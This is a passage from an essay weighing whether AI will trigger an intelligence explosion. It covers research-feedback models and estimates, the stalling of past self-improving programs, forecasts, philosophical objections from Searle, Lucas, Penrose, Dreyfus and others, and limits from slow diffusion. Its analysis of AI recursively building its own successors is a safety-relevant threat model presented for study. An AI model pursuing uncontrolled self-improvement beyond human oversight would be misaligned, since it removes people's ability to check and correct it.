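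Those 20 million would not necessarily do 20 million people's worth of good research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The usual economic models imply that enough students would.

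Copies also have to acquire skills before they can share them. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes that present models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. A model that can't learn on the job, as an apprentice does, has fewer skills to share.

### The feedback model

Researchers test step 5 of Good's argument with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for research in general:

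growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A is the level of AI technology. Most studies treat it as efficiency, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth the same researchers can produce.

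With a fixed human staff, E never changes, so growth slows as A rises. AI companies have avoided this partly by hiring. But suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ − β is 0.2, that factor is about 1.15, and the next doubling takes 1 ÷ 1.15, or 87%, as long as the last. If λ − β is −0.2, it takes 115% as long. These small differences compound with each doubling. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in every case.

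| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make A about 1,000 times as large. Even in the right-hand column that happens eventually, but there is no explosion.

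In the left-hand column, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Real growth would hit some limit first, as a growing population eventually does. Ord also shows that the infinite result depends on the choice of equation. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, progress grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

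Ord's other point is about generation time, his term for how long it takes to go round the loop once. If each generation of AI takes three months to build, only four can appear in a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Infinite improvement in a finite time would require the generation time to shrink towards zero.

When A grows, the same chips also do more AI work, which isn't quite the same as the AI becoming more intelligent. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats it as a lower bound, because AIs that do research could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

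### Published estimates

Economists usually report the ratio r = λ ÷ β. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, that is, when λ is greater than β.

For technology in general, r is far below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy, which gives an r of about 0.3. Even if research effort doubled each time technology did, each doubling would take roughly three times as long as the last.

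Software looks more promising. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's possible economic effects, relies on an earlier estimate of about 1.25 for returns to software research in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues use, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. These estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the areas the 90% interval extends below 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but says that developers should prepare for the possibility that returns are high enough.

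Chan and colleagues calculate how fast an explosion would be if Ho and Whitfill's central values were right. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast within about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at the present rate would then take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas Jones's model assumes that extra researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, λ − β would be about 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so r matters more here than the value of λ.

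The estimated value of r may be too high or too low. It comes from years when companies were also buying far more chips, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from the hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, which have been large. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by the number of authors on published papers, a rough proxy in an industry that keeps many of its methods secret.

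In a July 2026 paper, Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Under their condition, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. The second is the gain in research effort per index point, which is unknown. The third is how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms, about 6.5 on their scale. The gain in research effort therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

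They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over the period may understate the gain from the latest models. In a note on the paper, METR's Whitfill and Cunningham say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

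Tadepalli comes closest to answering the objection about the students and Radford. His model separates efficiency, the research output per chip on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Both have to grow fast enough for an explosion to happen. If only efficiency improves, a huge number of AI researchers wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more and more work. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1. When he ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, 49% of the runs produced an explosion.

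That is very close to even odds. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency is improving, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli found no explosions in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, and explosions in 85% of runs in the fastest fifth. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

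### Do self-improving programs run out of steam?

An older objection comes from experience. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, listed self-improvement as a topic for study, and Hall describes the fifty years of failure that followed. Douglas Lenat's programs AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which also revised its own search rules, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. Both seemed to work well at first, then stopped making progress. Many researchers decided that no program could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy".

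Yampolskiy gives a simple example of how self-improvement can stall. Some programs rewrite other programs to make them run faster. If programmers apply one to its own code, it might become 20% faster. A second pass might gain 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The gains run out because the sped-up program applies the same techniques as before, only more quickly, so it is a better machine in Good's terms but no better as a designer.

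Hall considers two further arguments for the objection. The first is that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimp-level AI, and humans may have a similar limit. The second is that any learner needs some bias about what to look for, and a stronger bias speeds up learning but narrows the range of things it can learn.

Hall replied that evolution searches for improvements much as AM did, and by the same reasoning should have stalled at single-celled life. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways, but science as a whole doesn't seem to, because somebody else eventually tries a different approach. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible, but only once there were many machines at the level of research scientists, so he expected any takeoff to be slower.

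I think Hall's replies are good, but they show only that a ceiling isn't inevitable.

Past failures are also much weaker evidence against this case than they once were. Hall wrote that automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI, and predicted that the first human-level AI systems would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it.

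Still, recent progress doesn't refute the objection. AI has kept improving while companies roughly tripled their chips and staff every year, and a program that improves itself would have to do so without that growth. In the feedback model, the objection is that β will always eventually exceed λ. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. They don't know how far AI could get before then, and an explosion that stopped after ten doublings would still have made AI about 1,000 times as efficient.

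### What holders of the view expect

Clark sees at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He means an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He says he holds this view reluctantly. He did not expect this to happen in 2026, but thought that a smaller model, well behind the best ones, might train its successor within a year or two. His forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion, since each successor may be harder to build than the last.

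Patel (2026) goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects them to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

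Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier in November 2026, after METR reported that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if it hadn't nearly arrived by the end of 2028, unless somebody slows things down. Forecasters had been much more cautious about a related question in a METR study from August 2025. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in the effective computing power behind AI would triple in speed by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

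Forecasts in this field have a mixed record, beginning with Good's. According to the website Boys Who Cried AI, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Experts still disagree, though by less than they used to. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

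## The case that machines compute and do not think

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about dates, but both assume that a machine could be more competent than a human expert. Earlier critics question this assumption. They argue that a computer only carries out operations on symbols, and that this is not thinking. Some claim only this, while others also conclude that machines will never perform as well as people.

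Critics often run together claims about a machine's inner life and claims about its performance. REINS's *Yet another misguided prediction about AI*, a 2017 blog post from a European research project, lists things that computers of the present kind will never be able to do, including writing good poems, giving psychological advice, mourning and understanding mathematics. Mourning is a matter of inner life, since a machine could write a moving eulogy without missing anybody, while the quality of its poems is a matter of performance, which anyone can judge by reading them. "Understanding mathematics" could be either. A landlord who needs a pump mended cares directly only about performance.

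### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle aimed his best-known argument at a program that Roger Schank and colleagues had written at Yale to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but people will answer that he didn't. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI concluded that the program literally understood the story.

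In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that they call some of the writing a story and some of it questions. With better rules and practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols are about).

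Searle presented the story to AI researchers and answered their objections. One objection, the systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room. The system would then be "just a part of him", and it couldn't understand Chinese because he doesn't.

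That last step doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's heart weighs about 300 grams, for example, but the man doesn't. Defenders of the systems reply can say that memorising the rules would put a second understander in the same head, one that understands Chinese talk about hamburgers while the English speaker understands none of it. Searle found this absurd. By the same reasoning, he thought, his stomach would understand things, since it can also be described as processing information. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that the story misleads people by making the program seem simple. A real one would need an enormous store of knowledge about the world, and few people have reliable intuitions about a system like that.

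The robot reply, which came from Yale, holds that the computer's symbols would be connected to things if it controlled a robot that could see through a camera and hammer nails. Searle first pointed out that this concedes his main point, because it adds something to the symbols. Then he imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of his answers move the arms, but he doesn't know that and understands no more than before. A defender can reply that it doesn't matter what he knows. If "valve" means valve because the robot uses the word while reliably finding and turning valves, the man inside doesn't need to know this, just as a single nerve cell doesn't need to know English.

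Searle gave a similar answer to people who proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain one nerve cell at a time. He replaced the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but he couldn't see how either the man or the pipes understood them.

John Searle denied only that running the right program is enough for thinking. He held that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers might think as well.

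### A room that gives repair advice

Suppose someone passes into the room a description, in Chinese, of the heating pump whose motor hums but whose shaft does not turn. The man looks up the symbols and hands back others, which are instructions to try turning the shaft by hand and to replace a particular part. The tenant follows them and the radiators warm up. Searle's argument allows for this, because he built the story so that the room's answers would be as good as a native speaker's.

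The same goes for design. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design better machines. If Searle's room produced plans for a better room, and that room produced plans for a still better one, the process would continue whether or not anyone inside understood the plans. So a machine's inability to think, in Searle's sense, is no reason to believe it cannot outdo us.

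Arguments about consciousness also leave open what machines can do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quoted the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and could feel "grief when its valves fuse". Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could know that any other person thinks. He imagined an examiner asking the machine why its sonnet compared somebody to a summer's day rather than a winter's day, and the machine answering that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing thought Jefferson would probably drop his objection if the machine could keep giving answers like this. Jefferson might not have, but a machine that can answer such questions is useful whether or not it thinks.

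Recent writers who doubt that machines can be conscious often don't deny that machines can be intelligent. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026) argues that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience, a view that allows for a highly intelligent machine with no experience. Earlier that year, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) argued that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program might create understanding without consciousness.

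Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a simulation of consciousness would not be conscious, just as a chip that simulates photosynthesis perfectly will never produce glucose, according to *Un article de Google DeepMind soutient que les LLM ne seront jamais conscients* (2026). He may be right about consciousness, but a program that simulates an engineer designing a valve produces an actual design, which a foundry can cast. Simulating a heating repair does not warm a flat, but a robot would fix the heating without having any experiences.

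### Can a machine originate anything?

Other arguments do predict a limit on what machines can achieve. The oldest comes from Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the accompanying *Notes by the Translator*, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. It "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform.

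Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine could do calculations that nobody had done before, as long as its users knew the sequence of operations. In one of her examples, eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations would take 330 punched operation cards if the machine used each card once, but only three if it could reuse them. She thought the engine might even compose music if somebody could express the rules of harmony as operations. But people would have to find those rules, because the engine had "no power of anticipating" any mathematical truth.

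Turing had several answers. He wrote that machines often surprised him, because it is hard to work out what follows from a set of instructions. People who think a machine can't surprise anyone assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher. Most importantly, he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside, so it would be strange to insist that the machine could only do what people knew how to order.

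Today's systems have proved him right about learning. No developer can write down the steps by which a language model finds the faulty line in a billing program. Developers still choose what to reward, though, and *AI and the doomsday scenario*, a 2026 essay, revives Lovelace's argument on that basis. It argues that AI systems get better at objectives that people supply, such as predicting the next word, while great discoveries replace the objective. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions with epicycles, which are circles moving on circles, and added more whenever the predictions went wrong. A computer could have kept adding epicycles and become excellent at predicting eclipses without ever discovering Kepler's laws or gravity. The essay concludes that recursive self-improvement is "nothing more than fiction" until somebody explains how a machine could escape the objectives,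 data and hardware that people give it.

The objection that machines don't originate anything is serious when the comparison is with Newton, but a mechanic who replaces a capacitor doesn't originate anything either. Jack Clark holds much the same view of most AI research. The essay also lists things AI has never done, such as forming a new mathematical concept or conceiving a fundamentally new version of its own software. The AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem shows that machines can find what no mathematician had found, but people posed the problem.

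A reader who was using AI to write a chemistry program commented below the essay that the AI did well on narrow parts of the code but lost sight of the larger goal. The reader still saw no reason why a machine that tried enough variants shouldn't find a real insight, and wondered only whether it would recognise one. Programmers can use tests to recognise much of what works in the billing program, but nobody had a test for general relativity before Einstein thought of it.

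### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought that a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel proves that minds are not machines. The theorem is about formal systems. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions with rules for deriving further statements from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that, for any consistent system capable of simple arithmetic, one can write an arithmetical statement, G, that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system".

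If the system could prove G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. This would contradict G, so a consistent system can't prove G. Since G states that the system can't prove it, G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to machines. Any machine has a limited number of types of operation, so a person could write out its workings as a formal system. The machine cannot prove that system's G, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can do. An engineer could add G to the machine's assumptions, but the result would be a different machine with a new G. Even a machine with a procedure for adding one such statement after another would have a G it could not prove.

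Turing had already discussed an argument of this kind. He pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits, and that a person can outdo only one machine at a time, while some other machine might know the answer. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He accepted that a machine could outdo people "in nearly all respects" and called the question it could not answer "niggling". His argument could therefore be correct even if machines became better than people at making and repairing things.

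Lucas's argument is probably wrong, because nobody knows that people are consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To assert G outright, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to describe his own mind, he has to know that he is consistent himself, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes how the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before Lucas published his paper. Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

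Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they drop once they notice them. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would prove every statement, whereas people reject some. But people could hold a contradiction that nobody has noticed. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians took 11 years to find the flaw. Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, added that a formal system for a whole human mind might be so complicated that nobody could write down its G.

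The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books and gave it a new form in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that statement, and F′ is supposed to capture my reasoning, so I can't be F. The philosopher David Chalmers thought the weak point was the claim that we can know our own reasoning is sound. Penrose replied that mathematicians do make mistakes but can correct them, and that his argument concerns only what they hold to be unassailably true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found "unassailable" too vague to help.

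*Provability of Consistency*, a paper from November 2026, challenges the argument in another way. It distinguishes Gödel's single formula for consistency from the assurance the mathematician David Hilbert had asked for, which concerns the derivations a system actually produces. Ordinary arithmetic can't prove the formula, but it can verify its own consistency in Hilbert's sense. It still can't prove G, so Lucas might not have been persuaded. But his further claim that minds, unlike machines, can reflect on their own reliability now looks much weaker.

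Penrose also believes that consciousness depends on quantum processes that no computation can reproduce. In a 2024 conversation, featured in FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?* in November 2026, he argued that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. The French article on Lerchner reports an interview in which he said that Gödel's theorem destroys AI's most important myth and that AI will never be conscious.

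That is a claim about inner life, but Penrose has also made one about performance. In Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, he called it "simply wrong" that neural networks, given enough training, will develop qualities that look like human understanding. That claim has become much harder to defend. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, shares many of Penrose's doubts about machine minds, but grants that language models seem to reason and joke, and appear to have passed Turing's test of imitating a person in conversation.

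In principle, Gödel's argument is about performance. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sorts objections to digital consciousness, groups it with those that challenge what a computer can compute, whatever the computer is made of. Turing's theorem is closer to everyday engineering. It implies that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish running. This limits automatic debugging, but no human programmer is known to be able to tell in every case either. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) studies limits on AI with Gödel's and Turing's results in mind, and explicitly does not claim that people are free of those limits.

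### Skill that follows no rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued from how experts behave. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he attacked the AI of the time, which consisted largely of rules that programmers had written. With his brother Stuart he later described how people learn to drive. A beginner changes gear at a speed the instructor names. A more practised driver listens to the engine. An expert just changes gear, and if asked for the rule will probably make one up. Dreyfus thought that experts respond directly to a whole situation, through a body that has dealt with many like it. He called this skilled coping. He thought more rules wouldn't produce it, because somebody has to judge when each rule applies, and a rule for that would need judgement too.

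Turing had seen part of this in 1950. Drivers stop at a red light and go at a green one, but may have no rule for a fault that shows both at once. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every such case, but denied that people therefore can't be machines. He distinguished these rules, which people consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are regularities in how their bodies work, such as squeaking when pinched. A driver with no rule for the broken light may still have a brain that works by such laws, which a machine could imitate. Failing to find these laws doesn't rule them out. Turing had written a small program that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

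Neural networks have made this reply much stronger, since they acquire skills without anyone writing rules for them. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not be enough, and the developers who succeeded mostly gave them up. He acknowledged in the 1990s that networks avoided his argument against rules, but he doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do unless they shared something like human bodies and needs. His remaining argument is therefore a prediction about unfamiliar situations, and experiments with robots can test how much of a mechanic's skill they can learn. Dreyfus's record on other performance questions was mixed. He harshly criticised computer chess in 1965 and lost a game to a program in 1967.

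### Words without things

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who study language and computing, make an argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A system that learns only from form never observes what the speaker intends to communicate, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

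Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land but becomes extremely good at predicting what B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still pass for B by praising the idea, although it couldn't build one or tell whether it would work. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with real sticks and bears, and Bender and Koller expect it to be no help.

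Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expect a machine's lack of understanding to show in its answers, including its answers to engineering problems. They gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies would not have helped someone facing the bear.

The best reply is that the octopus has too little text to learn from. Two islanders will rarely mention bears, while a language model learns from text in which millions of people describe sticks, animals, tools and what happened when they used them. Knowing how these words relate may be enough to give good advice about things one has never seen, much as a person blind from birth can give sensible advice about traffic lights. Developers have also given models more than form to learn from. An agent that edits a program and sees the tests fail has learned something about what the program does, and many models now train on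 pictures. Bender and Koller allowed that training on more than form could supply meaning, so their argument applies much less clearly to these systems than to GPT-2.

### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, who works in the AI industry, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping performance argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that to match human intelligence, engineers would have to reproduce what the brain and nervous system do. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, meaning that its parts and interactions keep changing, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and it never settles into a repeating pattern. According to Landgrebe and Smith, nobody can write equations that predict such a system well enough to stand in for it. Since a computer can run only what people or algorithms can express mathematically, they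 conclude that no computer will ever match human intelligence.

The first step is the weak one. Aircraft fly faster than birds, though their designers did not have to reproduce a bird. Similarly, a machine that repairs pumps has to get them working, but it does not have to reproduce a mechanic's thinking. Pumps are also well suited to repair by machine because engineers design them to behave predictably. Landgrebe and Smith use this predictability to distinguish ordinary machines from complex systems.

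Related arguments start from the brain's physics. Highfield's example is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they swamp any prediction. A digital computer rounds its numbers, so it can't faithfully follow even a simple chaotic system. Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that the brain's chemical signalling is too complex and too bound up with the body to reduce to yes-or-no logic. Turing answered this sort of objection with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine with continuously moving parts. A digital computer couldn't predict the analyser's exact output, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for π, it might choose 3.14 a little over half the time and nearby values otherwise, and a questioner couldn't tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a landlord who needs something repaired doesn't need a machine that reproduces a particular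 mechanic's next thought.

Landgrebe and Smith's better argument is that a language model learns from a sample of the past, so it will go wrong if the world keeps changing in ways the sample doesn't represent. This argument applies even though the model doesn't rely on equations for the world. Tenants, regulations and building sites change more from week to week than boilers do.

### What happens when the rules run out

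Written out for the broken pump, the arguments look like this:

| Argument | What machines supposedly lack | What should go wrong with repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searle | A grasp of meaning | Nothing |
| Seth and colleagues | Experience | Nothing |
| Lucas | The ability to see that their own G is true | Nothing |
| Lovelace | The power to originate | Faults that need a new idea |
| Penrose | Non-computable understanding | Faults that need real insight |
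| Dreyfus | A feel for the whole situation | Cases that no rule or example covers |
| Bender and Koller | A link between words and things | Requests unlike anything in the text |
| Landgrebe and Smith | A usable model of a changing world | Conditions unlike the training sample |

The last five rows all concern cases that nobody foresaw. Defenders of the view can use them to answer the story of the room that gets the pump mended. Searle assumed that the rule book was good enough. Real rules and training data come from past cases, and the man in the room can't notice when they no longer fit. Suppose a manufacturer sells a sealed pump whose shaft nobody can reach. The man would still tell the tenant to turn the shaft by hand. On this view, people rely on understanding when instructions fail. A mechanic knows that the test was meant to distinguish a jammed shaft from an electrical fault, and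 can think of another way to find out, such as measuring the current.

This is a much better argument than "it does not think, so it cannot outdo us", but it isn't a proof. A longer rule book might include the purpose of each test, and rules for choosing another test that serves the same purpose. The man would then send out the right advice about the sealed pump, still without knowing what a pump is. No thought experiment can settle whether training produces anything like that longer book.

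An experiment could test whether a machine understands what it repairs, if both sides agreed in advance on which problems count as unforeseen. Without that agreement, a critic can attribute any success to something similar in the training data, and an enthusiast can excuse any failure by saying the next model will do better. Testers could give the machine pumps that came onto the market after its training ended, with faults they had kept secret, and give the same pumps to mechanics who hadn't seen them either. Because people who understand pumps still make mistakes, the testers would measure how much further the machine's success rate falls than the mechanics' does, from familiar pumps to these.

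In the landlord's imaginary trial, it fell much further. The critics predict that a gap like this will remain however much data and computing developers add, while their opponents expect it to shrink. Even if the gap were permanent, the mechanic would keep the lead only where new faults are common.

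## The case that physical work and institutions will set the pace

Even a robot that handled every fault, familiar or new, better than the mechanic might not mend many pumps in its first year. The landlord would have to order enough robots, insure them, persuade tenants to let them in and find somebody to repair the robots. All of this takes time, however intelligent the robots are. People who make this case mostly accept that AI may become very capable, but they doubt that the world will change as fast as AI improves.

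The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known name in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. Some readers wrongly took "normal" to mean unimportant. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

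### From a new method to a mended pump

Kapoor and Narayanan describe four stages between the laboratory and the economy, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Invention produces a new method, such as a way to train robots from video. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a robot that fits into a boiler cupboard. Adoption is a landlord's decision to use the robot. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may need insurers to rewrite their policies and courts to decide who pays for a flood.

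Safety concerns slow progress most where mistakes are serious. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor suspected an infection. A program for predicting pump failures would have the same flaw if it relied on whether someone had already called a mechanic.

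Machines also learn more slowly outside a computer. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data for further improvements. That took more than two decades, because a company can't put millions of half-trained cars on the road. Kapoor and Narayanan expect similarly slow progress wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is hard. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so AI may have to repeat the loop separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

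Organisations then have to rearrange themselves around the technology. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, describes how people who expect fast change would reply. An electric motor couldn't adapt itself to an old factory, but a flexible enough AI might fit into a job as it stands. Firms that disregard the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could also force cautious competitors to follow. These are good replies about factory layouts, but they are less convincing about the sepsis tool, which failed because nobody had found the mistake before doctors depended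 on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would remove the limits. In September 2025 their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, argued that many of the limits are external to the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a more intelligent repair robot would still need a tenant to let it in. They also told readers not to change their minds because of news about capabilities, since they don't count a disappointing model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

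That is consistent, but it means only evidence about how people use AI can test the view, and such evidence arrives slowly. The essay's figures come from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects unlike past ones. He also observed that programmers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt. This is a problem for the argument from diffusion, because an AI company can invent a tool, build it and adopt it in the same office.

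### The part that does not speed up

Amdahl's law gives the arithmetic of bottlenecks. It bears the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who pointed out in the 1960s that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. If a fraction p of a job runs s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

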